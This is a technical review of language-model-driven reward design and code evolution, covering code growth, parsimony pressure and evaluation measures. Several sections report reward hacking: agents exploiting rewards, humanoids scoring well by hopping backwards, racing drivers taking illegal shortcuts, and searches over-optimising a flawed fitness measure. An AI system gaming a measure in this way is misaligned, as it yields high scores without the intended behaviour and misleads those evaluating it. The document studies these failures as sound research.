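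More search can also shorten code. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), increasing the number of model calls from 45 to 200 cut programs from 80 lines to 59 and raised the success rate from 40% to 70%. Those programs were policies, though, and a model may detect a redundant line in a policy more easily than a redundant term in a reward.

### Short rewards that are hard to read

A weighted sum is easy to read because a reader can examine one term at a time, but the effect of the weights is harder to see. In the button program, changing the bonus for being near from 0.5 to 0.05 would cut the reward for 100 steps of hovering from 46 to 1, so pressing would earn more reward than hovering. A one-digit change like this looks trivial in a list of revisions but can matter more than a new term.

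The key-and-door reward had a similar problem. Its first version gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key. The revised version removed this bonus and made other changes. The policy trained on it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 29% in a trial of the first version.

Names and comments can also mislead. Ma and colleagues print a second reward for the robot hand that did better than the human-written one. Its `distance_reward` averages this quantity over the fingertips:

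$$\exp(-10 \cdot \text{distance} \cdot \text{close})$$

Here "close" is 1 if the fingertip is within 10 cm of the object and 0 otherwise. A fingertip 5 cm away contributes 0.61, while one 20 cm away contributes 1, so the term gives a larger reward for distant fingertips. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies unless every fingertip is close, and this penalty probably keeps the hand near the object.

The same program computes a measure of rotation and limits it with a line that, according to its comment, keeps the value between 0 and 1. The value can actually fall to −1, where the rotation reward is highest. This happens to be correct, because the value is −1 when the object's quaternion matches the target's with all four signs reversed, and both quaternions represent the same orientation. The program has only a handful of terms, but a reader who trusted its comments would misunderstand two of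 them.

A model can write a reward term that uses a missing input. In *PROF* (2025), which searches for rewards to use with recorded demonstrations, a model wrote a penalty based on `prev_action`, which the system never supplied, and performance fell. The penalty looks sensible, so a reader has to know which inputs exist to spot the mistake.

### Distance from the reference reward

The number of terms reveals little about whether revision changes what behavior a reward encourages. The BIRD team examined this with EPIC, a measure Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021 that ignores differences in scaling and potential-based shaping.

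EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the expectation stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If R is only a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms cancel and C is 0. Adding shaping to a reward therefore leaves its standard form unchanged.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

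$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 3 doesn't change the distance. Equivalent rewards, such as `plain` and `shaped` in the three-state button task, have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

The team measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written reference reward, which the language model never saw. They analyzed Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, with ten searches per task.

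On Meta-World, the first three methods had distances of about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The distance was about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method and 0.65 for random rewards. Even the first drafts were fairly similar to the reference, and revision didn't bring them closer. Between the first round and the last, the distance fell significantly in 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in 10. Chance alone would produce about one or two significant results among 40, so the single fall means little, but the ten rises are probably not all due to chance. The rises were small, and no method's average distance increased by more than 0.06.

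Results on MuJoCo were more mixed. Eureka and RDA moved away from the reference by 0.06 and 0.08, the Gran Turismo method did not move, and CARD moved 0.10 closer. CARD's improvement came mostly from two tasks where its first rewards were little better than random.

The team cites this analysis as further evidence that revision is mostly incremental, but successive rewards can be equally far from the reference and still differ greatly from each other, just as two towns can both be 50 km from a third and 100 km apart. Measuring the distance between successive rewards would be a better test.

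The sampled transitions also came from competent policies. In the button task, a competent arm reaches and presses the button, so the sample would contain little or no hovering. A reward that scored hovering highly could therefore look close to a sound one.

Closeness to the reference did not predict the benchmark score either. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. This is not very surprising, because the best reward for a limited learner can differ from a plain description of the task, as it did in Hungry-Thirsty, where the best reward penalized thirst.

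A growing EPIC distance from the reference reward could mean that a search is adapting the reward to its learner or that it is drifting towards an exploit, and EPIC doesn't distinguish between the two. The reference reward is also imperfect, as shown by the humanoids that scored well by hopping backwards. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a drawer had a correlation of −0.30 with the human-written reward, yet it scored almost 12 on a scale where training directly on the task score earns 0 and the human-written reward earns 1.

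## EvoTrace: does code evolved by language models grow?

Several teams have tracked code length as language models evolved programs other than rewards. The largest dataset, EvoTrace, comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 121 searches of 100 iterations each, run with four frameworks and five language models. Of the 16 tasks, six are mathematical problems in Python, such as circle packing, and ten are programming contest problems in C++. Scoring a program requires running it once, without training a policy.

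### A third more code

On the mathematics tasks, the best program ended up with a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the program the search started from, called the seed, and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest tasks both ratios stayed near 1.0. (The paper gives two different splits of the 121 runs between mathematics and contests, so the medians may be slightly off.)

The contest seeds were much larger, so the ratios are hard to compare. Adding 40 lines makes a 120-line program 1.33 times as long, but a 1,200-line program only 1.03 times as long. The contest programs may have gained as many lines as the mathematical ones.

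Growth of a third isn't necessarily bloat, since scores rose too. But Pelleriti and colleagues tracked only the best program found so far, which would miss most classical bloat. In Langdon's first multiplexer run, the best program so far would have stopped changing once it reached the perfect score, before nearly all of the growth. In EvoTrace, the median search reached its best score three quarters of the way through on mathematics tasks and about halfway through on contest tasks. Any growth in other programs after that point doesn't affect the ratios.

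Most iterations went into branches that didn't lead to the best program. The final best program was typically six edits away from the seed on mathematics tasks and four on contest tasks. Growth of a third over six edits is about 5% per edit. One of Langdon's trees had 15,495 nodes at generation 400. If its earliest ancestor had a few dozen nodes, it grew by an average of between 1% and 2% per generation. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts lines and the other counts nodes, and because Langdon's trees grew much faster at first. Still, it suggests that classical programs became enormous because the runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of generations, and that each step of a language-model search may add proportionally more code than a generation of classical evolution.

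### Deleted lines that return

Much of the code that these searches add repeats lines they had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues compared each added line with the lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a deleted one, typically five iterations after the deletion. In one search, an edit changed `cooling_rate = 0.99992` to 0.99988. The old line was back within five iterations, disappeared again four iterations later, and returned five iterations after that.

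The main text describes the matches as byte-identical. But according to an appendix, the rate also includes lines that return with different numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats is probably lower. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Part of that rise may be automatic, because deleted lines accumulate and a common line such as `else:` becomes more likely to match one.

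This cycling wastes iterations, but it also limits growth, because repeatedly swapping a line with its old version doesn't lengthen the program.

### Edits and constants

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits into nine overlapping types. Tuning, which changes only numbers, was the most common. A local refinement adjusts an existing routine, an architectural change replaces a core part of the algorithm, and a refactor rearranges code without changing what it does. Composition adds a component beside the existing ones, and pruning removes one. The other three types are bug fixes, efficiency improvements and changes of external library.

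The most common edits were not the most likely to raise the score. The odds ratio for an improvement was 3.58 for library changes, 1.61 for efficiency improvements and 1.55 for architectural changes. The figure for library changes is shaky because it rests on 104 edits, and this was the one type that the model could not label reliably when the team compared its labels with a person's. In the paper's example, the new program imports two optimisation libraries, but its parent seems to have contained little except a placeholder comment, so almost any working program would have scored higher.

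The team also tested how much tuning constants could achieve without changing a program's structure. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick up to eight constants in each, and tuned these with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next values. With 24 trials per program, 22 of the 36 improved. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, the search had reached a score of 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning raised one of its earlier programs to 0.886.

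On those tasks, the structure the search added late in the run was apparently unnecessary. Comparing the lengths of the tuned and final programs would show how much of the late growth was bloat.

### Measuring tokens and lines

In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) studied searches for optimisation algorithms and measured code size in tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code). In LLaMEA, one of the systems they tested, token counts tended to rise during a search, especially with GPT-4o. They also calculated cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, but relied mainly on tokens because each system's set-up strongly influenced the other measures. For example, one prompt required every tunable setting to be a function parameter, which inflated the parameter count.

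More complex code tended to score better on two tasks, general numerical optimisation and packing items into bins. It tended to score worse on the third, finding a short round trip through a set of cities. Scores and length both tend to rise during a search, so the positive correlations don't show that the extra code helped. The negative correlation is more informative because it runs against that trend. On the round-trip task, one system found a near-optimal solution within 20 evaluations and never improved on it, so any later growth in its code was bloat in the strict sense.

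The prompt can prevent such growth. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of LLaMEA, compared six versions of the search, with five runs of 100 programs each. When every prompt told the model to "refine and simplify" the selected program, token counts stayed fairly stable or fell. The best-scoring version alternated this prompt with one that asked for an entirely new program, and replaced its current program only with a better one. It avoided bloat, while programs from the other versions often grew without a proportional gain in score. Five runs per version is a small sample, and the best version differed from most of the others in its selection rule as well as its prompts.

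The fall from 80 lines to 59 in *Code Evolution for Control* is doubtful. The paper's results table gives only 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. If the table is right, the longer search made the lunar-lander policy longer. The 59 lines are also the length of a single best policy, so even a real difference could be due to chance. The paper lists cyclomatic complexity among its measures but reports no values for it.

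### Growth without selection

Under the size equation, a language model can lengthen programs even without selection. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) give an example in *Another Turn, Better Output?*. They gave four models 50 short data-analysis problems in Python and told them to improve each answer eleven times. At each turn the model saw only its previous answer, without the original problem, and they kept every new version whether it worked or not.

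When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to "refine" the code, its twelfth version was on average 44 times as long as its first. When it was told to maximise readability, the twelfth version was about ten times as long. GPT-3.5's code grew to only about four times its original length when the model was told to improve it. These ratios are high partly because the first answers were short.

Up to 90% of Claude's first answers passed their tests, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth version. A search that selected for passing tests would have discarded most of this code, so selection can keep a language model's code short. In the ant experiments, by contrast, growth depended on selection, and *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites an early genetic programming finding that growth was proportional to selection pressure.

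Programs also get longer as their requirements grow. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs to meet new requirements, and the code became more verbose in 75.5% of the runs. One main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Much of it was near-identical code for seven command-line options, which the agent could have moved into a shared helper function. New features need some new code, so only the duplication is clearly waste. Programs in a reward search could grow the same way if the model added a term for every problem in the training log.

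### Habits that limit drift

Other experiments found that language models returned to the same few programs. *Mutation Without Variation* had language models mutate small grid-world programs, similar to those of the artificial ant, 300 times in a row without selection. The researchers reduced each program to a skeleton by replacing every action, direction and test with a general label. The median chain of 300 mutations produced only about ten different skeletons. Random subtree mutation, the classical method, produced about 143, even with a limit on tree depth to stop the programs from growing.

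The paper doesn't report program sizes, but its results imply a limit on how many different sizes a chain can contain. Programs with the same skeleton have the same number of nodes, so a chain with ten skeletons can have at most ten sizes. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs, much like the cooling rate in EvoTrace.

These habits depend on the prompt and the model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons per chain, while a request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with one skeleton. The same model had made Python code 44 times as long, so a model that repeats itself in one setting can still lengthen code in another.

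Ordinary code also tends to settle down. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 revise 230 pieces of Java code for readability five times. The first revisions made large changes and the later ones converged on a stable version, although prompts that focused on naming could make the model switch names back and forth. Even Claude's Python code stopped growing eventually. When told to "make it better", the model reached 44 times the original length by the fifth version and stayed close to that until the twelfth. (A limit of 10,000 tokens per answer may have contributed.)

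In EvoTrace, programs grew from small seeds but stayed about the same size when the seeds were large. Perhaps a model has a typical length for a given kind of program and prompt, and its revisions move programs towards that length. Suppose the typical length is 100 lines and each edit closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After six edits, a 60-line seed would have about 79 lines, or 1.31 times its original length, while a 100-line seed would not change. Running the same task from a short seed and a long one would test this idea.

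### Which explanations of bloat survive

Removal bias and crossover bias depend on random branch swaps, so they don't apply here. The new evidence also counts against the other two classical explanations. Protection against damage is unlikely to matter much, because lineages of four to six edits leave little time for well-padded programs to spread. The abundance of long programs also matters little, because the model keeps returning to ten skeletons.

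An older idea, known as hitchhiking, is better supported. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* describes how useless pieces of code in early genetic algorithms became attached by chance to useful ones. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists hitchhiking among the theories of bloat. Language models create many opportunities for it, since about two thirds of the edits in EvoTrace had more than one label. One edit deleted a whole phase of an optimiser and changed several constants, and the score rose by 0.067. Selection acts on the whole edit, so an addition that does nothing can survive alongside a change that helps. The unused `rotation_temp` in Eureka's reward for the robot hand persisted in this way.

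The model's own tendency to add or remove code is the explanation for code growth with the most direct support. Javaji and colleagues observed growth without any selection, and the LLaMEA study found that asking the model for simplicity could stop the growth.

### From these programs to rewards

None of these programs is a reward, so their growth rates are only a rough guide to how rewards grow. A five-round Eureka search revises its first reward at most four times. At 5% per edit, a 20-line reward would gain about four lines, or roughly one or two new terms. Rewards grew more than that in the published revisions, which probably overstate the growth.

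The prompt's effect probably carries over to reward programs, because it comes from the model and not from the task. But simplifying a reward is riskier than simplifying a mathematical program. Deleting a line from a circle-packing program loses nothing if the packing stays just as good, whereas deleting the button program's force penalty would lose something even if the score stayed the same.

Tuning takes far more compute for rewards than for mathematical programs, because each trial of a reward requires a training run rather than a quick run of the program. Twenty-four such trials would use more than half the budget of most searches in the BIRD study. Reward scores also vary by chance between training runs, so a useless term is more likely to be kept because it was in a program that scored well.

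Cycling may be as common in reward searches, since Eureka's prompt includes only the best program so far and its training log. If one round removed the button program's proximity bonus, later prompts would not include the fact that an earlier reward had contained it, or the reason it was removed. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted. For a reward, the prompt would also need to include the behaviour that led to the deletion, such as an arm hovering beside the button.

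## Robots and racing cars: high scores for the wrong behaviour

A reward search can include a description of an agent's misbehaviour in the next prompt so that the language model can fix the reward program. This works only if the search detects the misbehaviour, which depends on how it measures success. In several recent searches for robots and racing cars, the success measure gave high scores to the wrong behaviour.

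### An agent that walked in circles

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* studied rewards for small grid worlds and found that first drafts mostly failed in two ways. Some programs gave the agent too many small rewards. On the key-and-door task discussed earlier, one program gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps added up to 1, the most that the environment gives for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Other programs contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. More rarely, a bonus was too small to guide the agent.

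The circling agent exploited its reward program, which was detectable from its low success rate. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the system flagged any reward whose agent had an average return above 0.5 but a success rate below 20%. The language model then revised the program, up to three times. On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 58% of the time with first-draft rewards and 98% with revised ones. On a second task in a corridor, success rose from 31% to 87%.

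More rounds therefore seem to have reduced this kind of exploit, but the warnings explain only part of the improvement. The revision prompts also listed common faults to avoid, which the first-draft prompts did not. Success on the two tasks was 69% and 12% with neither the list nor specific warnings, and 88% and 71% with the list alone. In a stricter comparison, first drafts and revisions had the same guidance, and three language models wrote rewards for both tasks. None of the six differences between first drafts and revisions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

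The warning also gave false alarms. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching it off raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. The warning may flag a good reward too early, because an agent that has learned to collect a bonus for the key but not yet to reach the goal can also have a high return and a low success rate. On running tasks, which have no specific point at which the agent succeeds, the warning systematically gave false alarms.

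### Humanoids that hop backwards

Comparing return with success also fails when the measure of success can be exploited. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which search method had produced each one. They scored completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected) on five-point scales. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only the 24 and 17 clips, respectively, that both had rated.

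Ratings of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark's score on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly on HumanoidBench (0.26). Of 67 policies trained for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, with the robots flailing instead of walking or crawling.

The BIRD team wrote the backward-hopping and rocking policies mentioned earlier to check whether the learning algorithm alone was to blame. Both policies scored highly, which showed that the reference reward was also at fault. For walking, this reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed near 1 m/s and low effort. None of these terms depends on which way the robot faces or how it uses its legs. An ordinary walk should also score well, but not necessarily higher than a backward hop.

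Most of the search methods ranked reward programs by the reference reward, so they could select a program for scoring well on a faulty fitness measure. The humanoids therefore did not necessarily exploit the programs that trained them. If one program produced a steady walk that scored 80% and another produced flailing that scored 85%, the search would keep the second, and a better search would do so more reliably.

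The BIRD team expects stronger methods to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. This remains a hypothesis because the team did not compare ratings from early and late rounds. The team's final comparison of methods used a different score, average forward speed, which helps with only one of the two tricks. It gives almost no credit for rocking in place but still gives full marks for hopping backwards at 1 m/s.

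### Judging behaviour by watching it

Some faults are hard to see on video. In one of the Assistax tasks, an arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. This is a real case similar to the arm that punches the button. The reference reward includes contact force, but a brief spike probably lowers a total over 1,000 steps only slightly. The fault was again in the measure, here the reference reward, and without ratings for each round we can't tell whether further search made it worse. A separate Assistax reward, which represents human preferences, did give the policy a low score.

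A person watching the clip might well have missed the force. The raters gave Assistax clips an average completion score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark gave them 0.24. The camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target.

The study's automatic judge, Claude Opus 5, differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on the highest-scoring policies, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Such a judge is therefore least reliable when a search has to choose between good policies. It also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the team noticed this only when people looked at the clips.

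Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted a driver that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship is hard to express as a number, so they used an automatic judge during the search instead of a numerical fitness measure. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained drivers on five of them. The judge, a vision-language model, compared the drivers in pairs using video and game data, and a person gave written feedback on the winner. Its choices matched those of human experts on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%).

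A filter also used earlier judgements to help choose which five rewards to train, giving priority to those that would have ranked past drivers in the same order as the judge. But the filter needed about 100 judgements to predict results much better than chance, and each search collected at most 40.

After the search, the Gran Turismo team measured how long each final driver spent off the track or in contact with other cars. A driver passed if its figures were no worse than the worst from five drivers trained on Sony's hand-written reward. All ten searches with human feedback produced a driver that passed, and three of those drivers also finished higher on average than Sony's. Only three of ten searches did so when a language model's description of the driving replaced the human feedback.

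Some drivers gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. They exploited their rewards, which presumably added more for progress than they deducted for leaving the track. Such a reward can survive selection if the judge misses the shortcut or does not penalise it, so the two kinds of exploit can occur together. Without human feedback, performance tended to diverge over the rounds, so more iterations did not reliably correct the faults and may have made some worse.

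The comparison may overstate the advantage of a human observer. The language model that wrote the automatic descriptions was instructed not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, while the human observer was free to do so.

The difference between a fair driver and a reckless one often depended on the weights of the reward's terms. Missing terms were probably not the main problem, since all 200 rewards from the searches with human feedback included penalties for collisions and for leaving the track. In one test, the team adjusted only the weights of a poor reward until it correlated almost perfectly with the best reward on a set of recorded laps. A driver retrained with the adjusted reward finished higher but collided more often. As with EPIC, a close match on recorded behaviour did not guarantee similar policies.

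### Scoring a reward without training a policy

*PROF* does without trained policies altogether during its search. It works from recordings of a robot's behaviour, one of which serves as the expert's. The score of a reward program depends on how many other recordings it ranks below the expert's:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau_i)\le\lambda\big] + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tilde\tau_h)<\lambda\big]\right)$$

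Here R(τ) is the total reward the program gives recording τ. Each τᵢ is one of N ordinary recordings, and each τ̃ₕ is one of H = 10,000 copies of the expert's recording with small random errors added. The bracketed conditions count as 1 if true and 0 if false. The threshold λ is 1% above the expert's return, so other good recordings can score slightly higher than the expert's without lowering S. If 90% of the ordinary recordings and 60% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, S is 0.75.

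A program can score well on this measure even if a policy trained on its reward would learn nothing about the task. Suppose a program returns 1 at every step, the expert's recording has 1,000 steps, and no other recording is longer. The threshold is then 1,010, every other recording earns at most 1,000, and S is a perfect 1.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o first writes five programs. In each later round, it compares the best program so far with the worst and writes five revisions of the best. The table shows the performance of policies trained with the top-scoring program after different numbers of rounds. On each data set, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each figure is the total for a group of data sets.

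| Data sets | No revision | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (9) | 686.4 | 724.8 | 719.1 | 700.0 |
| Mazes (6) | 397.8 | 405.8 | 409.4 | 404.4 |
| Robot hand (8) | 129.2 | 124.4 | 150.1 | 130.6 |

In every group, policies did worse after three rounds than after two, even though the top program's S can only rise or stay the same as the search continues. The researchers call this reward hacking. Here the reward programs themselves scored highly on a faulty fitness measure, and too many rounds made the problem worse.

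The decline is modest and comes from only one search per data set, so chance may explain some of it. The main results use one round for the first group and two for the others. These were the best choices in the table, but no one could have identified them from S alone. That would have required training and testing the policies, which the method was designed to avoid during the search.

### Four versions of a walking reward

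*PROF* prints the winning program at each stage for three tasks, so readers can measure its growth by counting statements. The table gives these counts for the two-legged walker, excluding comments, blank lines and documentation. The last column gives the trained policy's score, with its standard deviation over five training runs.

| Revision rounds | Lines | Statements | Reward terms | Policy score |
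|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 19 | 5 | 64.8 ± 15.6 |
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 8 | 82.4 ± 1.8 |
| 2 | 64 | 38 | 12 | 78.1 ± 4.7 |
| 3 | 89 | 44 | 14 | 77.8 ± 2.8 |

The number of statements grew by about a third per round, much faster than the 5% per edit in EvoTrace. The other two printed rewards also grew, from 45 lines to 91 for a maze and from just over 40 to 73 for opening a door. These are only three examples, but average token use per round also rose in all three groups of data sets, which the researchers attribute to increasingly complex rewards. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it specifies a weighted sum of several types of reward, whereas the Gran Turismo prompts call for as few terms as possible.

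The walker's first revision made the program longer and the policy better. The next two added 20 statements, and the policy got slightly worse. Some of the new code raised S, the search's fitness measure, so not all of this growth is bloat in the strict sense. For example, the last version penalises every change in the height or angle of the torso. The researchers note that this penalty has nothing to do with the task but led to a higher S.

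The noisy copies probably explain why. Suppose the torso rises by 1 cm in one step, and the random error adds or subtracts 2 cm. The apparent change is 3 cm up or 1 cm down, an average size of 2 cm. The penalty is therefore larger on average for the noisy copies than for the expert, which improves the program's score without helping the robot walk.

Other additions had almost no effect of their own. The second revision penalised bad posture in the current state as well as the next one. Because each next state becomes the current state one step later, the program now penalised nearly every state twice. Multiplying the two existing penalties by 1.5 would have had nearly the same effect without the eight extra statements.

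The last version also uses two missing inputs, `goal_x` and the `prev_action` mentioned earlier, although the prompt forbids using information not given. Both are optional, and the code checks that they have a value before using them. Because neither is supplied, the four statements inside those checks never run, so they are neutral code and cannot have harmed the walker.

In the last reward for opening the door, the model set `prev_action` to zero at every step, so a penalty meant to discourage abrupt changes penalises any movement, but only by a few hundredths per step. The researchers blame this penalty for a fall in the policy's score from 8.1 to 2.9. A likelier cause is that the same revision also deducted 5 for every step on which the latch and door barely moved, including while the hand was reaching for the handle.

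The final reward for the maze adds random numbers to encourage exploration, although the policy learns from fixed recordings and can't explore. The random numbers also make S depend partly on luck, so a search that keeps the highest score favours rewards with lucky draws.

The walker's reward is hard to read for another reason. With descriptive names, two parts of the last version look like this:

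```
progress = next_speed - speed        # labelled as a change in position
reward += 2.0 * progress
...
acceleration = abs(next_speed - speed)
reward -= 0.5 * acceleration
```

The same difference appears in the program as "progress" in one place and "acceleration" in another. Ignoring discounting, the progress term adds up over an episode to twice the difference between the final and initial speeds, much as a shaping term would, so it does not reward distance covered. The acceleration term penalises the robot whenever it speeds up or slows down.

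All four versions also penalise the walker when its torso is above 1.0 m, because the prompt gave 0.8 to 1.0 m as the allowed range. The simulator's code sets the upper limit at 2.0 m. The penalty matches its comment and the prompt, so a reader would have to check the simulator to find the mistake.

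## Penalising length: symbolic regression operators

In *PROF*, the walker's reward grew from 24 statements to 44 after its first revision, while the policies trained with it got slightly worse. A search could discourage such growth by favouring shorter programs, which genetic programming researchers call parsimony pressure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-Meta-SR*, which used GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini to evolve selection operators for symbolic regression, the search for formulas that fit a data set. A selection operator is the code that picks which formulas become parents.

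The search for these operators has the same two loops, although the operators are not rewards. To score one operator, the system runs GP with it on four data sets, using 100 formulas and 30 generations. It then measures how well the resulting formulas predict data not used for fitting. Scoring an operator takes hundreds of seconds on average.

### A line limit and a survival rule

Each run keeps 20 operators and lasts 20 generations. In every generation, the model writes 19 new operators, each combining two parents, and one more by varying the best operator so far. The prompt limits the code to 30 lines and gives the length of each parent. The system then pools the 20 old and 20 new operators and keeps half of them based on both score and length.

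Under this rule, one operator dominates another if it scores at least as high and is no longer. Each operator Oⱼ loses points for every operator Oᵢ that dominates it:

$$s(O_j) = -\sum_{O_i \succeq O_j} \mathrm{sim}(O_i, O_j)$$

Here sim measures how similar the two pieces of code are, from 0 to 1. The 20 operators with the highest s survive.

Suppose operator A scores 0.85 with 40 lines. B is mostly the same code (similarity 0.9) and also scores 0.85, but has 60 lines. C scores 0.80 with 70 lines and has a similarity of 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B. D scores only 0.70 but has 30 lines. Nothing dominates A or D, so both have an s of 0. C gets −0.5 and B gets −0.9. B is therefore removed first, although it outscores C and D, because the rule most heavily penalises padded copies of shorter programs.

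The table shows the median score and length of the best operators with and without these controls. Some runs also had design advice in the prompt, such as keeping the parents diverse.

| Model and prompt | With length control | Without length control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with advice | 0.84, 43 lines | 0.84, 80 lines |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 0.75, 41 lines | 0.75, 222 lines |
| GPT-5 Mini, with advice | 0.85, 50 lines | 0.85, 124 lines |
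| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 0.81, 36 lines | 0.80, 211 lines |

Length control cut the code by about half to four fifths and hardly changed the scores. Most of the extra code was therefore bloat in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues also say that length control made the search more effective. Scores may have risen faster with it, but the final scores in the table don't show a benefit.

Each setting had only three runs, and only one of the runs behind the 222-line figure finished within the 24-hour limit. The comparison also changed more than the preference for short code, because without length control new operators replaced all the old ones except the best, instead of competing with them for places. The experiments don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the survival rule either. The models often exceeded the 30-line limit, since all four medians are above it.

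The design advice included a request for "clear, concise logic with minimal complexity", which may partly explain why the uncontrolled programs were so much shorter with the advice than without it. This would fit the earlier LLaMEA result, in which a request to simplify kept code length stable.

A model can also meet a line limit by packing more code into each line. The whole button program would fit on one line without being any simpler. In these experiments the number of tokens fell too, so packing can't explain all of the reduction.

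### Fixed penalties, ties and tournaments

The survival rule descends from a long series of methods in genetic programming. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty c for each node from a program's fitness f, so that selection acts on f − cℓ, where ℓ is the program's length.

Choosing c is difficult. *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) points out that a fixed penalty can come to dominate fitness late in a run. Suppose c is 0.01. Early on, one ant program may eat 20 more pellets than another and be 100 nodes longer, so its extra penalty of 1 hardly matters. Later, one good program may eat just one more pellet than another and be 200 nodes longer. Its extra penalty of 2 then gives it the lower fitness, although it is the better ant.

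A penalty can also ruin a run. *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming* (Soule and Foster, 1998) traced poor average results under parsimony pressure to failed populations that obscured the success of the others. For example, nine runs that score 90 and one that scores 0 average 81, which looks worse than ten runs at 85. Someone who can run only one reward search might prefer the steadier method even if the penalised one usually did better.

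Lexicographic selection needs no penalty coefficient because it compares fitness first and uses length only to break ties. This works best where ties are common, as on the 6-multiplexer. If fitness is an average distance or speed, two trained policies will almost never tie exactly, so length will rarely affect selection.

Luke and Panait proposed tournaments in which length affects selection even when programs are not tied on fitness. In a proportional tournament, a set share of the contests are won by the shortest program instead of the fittest. A double tournament first selects programs by fitness, then holds a second contest among the winners that favours smaller programs. According to Zhang and colleagues, Luke and Panait later ran experiments on tasks including the multiplexer and symbolic regression, and found that the double tournament performed particularly well.

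Pareto selection treats fitness and length as separate goals and keeps every program that no other program dominates. Among earlier methods, it is the closest to the rule in *LLM-Meta-SR*, which adds the similarity measure. The weakness of Pareto selection is that it always keeps the shortest program, even a useless one, unless an equally short program is fitter. A reward program that always returns 0 could survive the whole search.

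Riccardo Poli's Tarpeian method, from 2003, gives a random share of the longer-than-average programs the worst possible fitness, usually without testing them. In a reward search, this would save training runs. If 20 of 40 rewards were longer than average and the share was 30%, the search would skip about six runs, but it would do so without checking what the extra code in those rewards was for.

### A penalty recalculated every generation

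Poli and McPhee (2008), in *CES-480 Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, used the size equation to set the price automatically. If selection acts on f − cℓ, the expected change in mean length is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f - c\ell) = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$$

This is zero when

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

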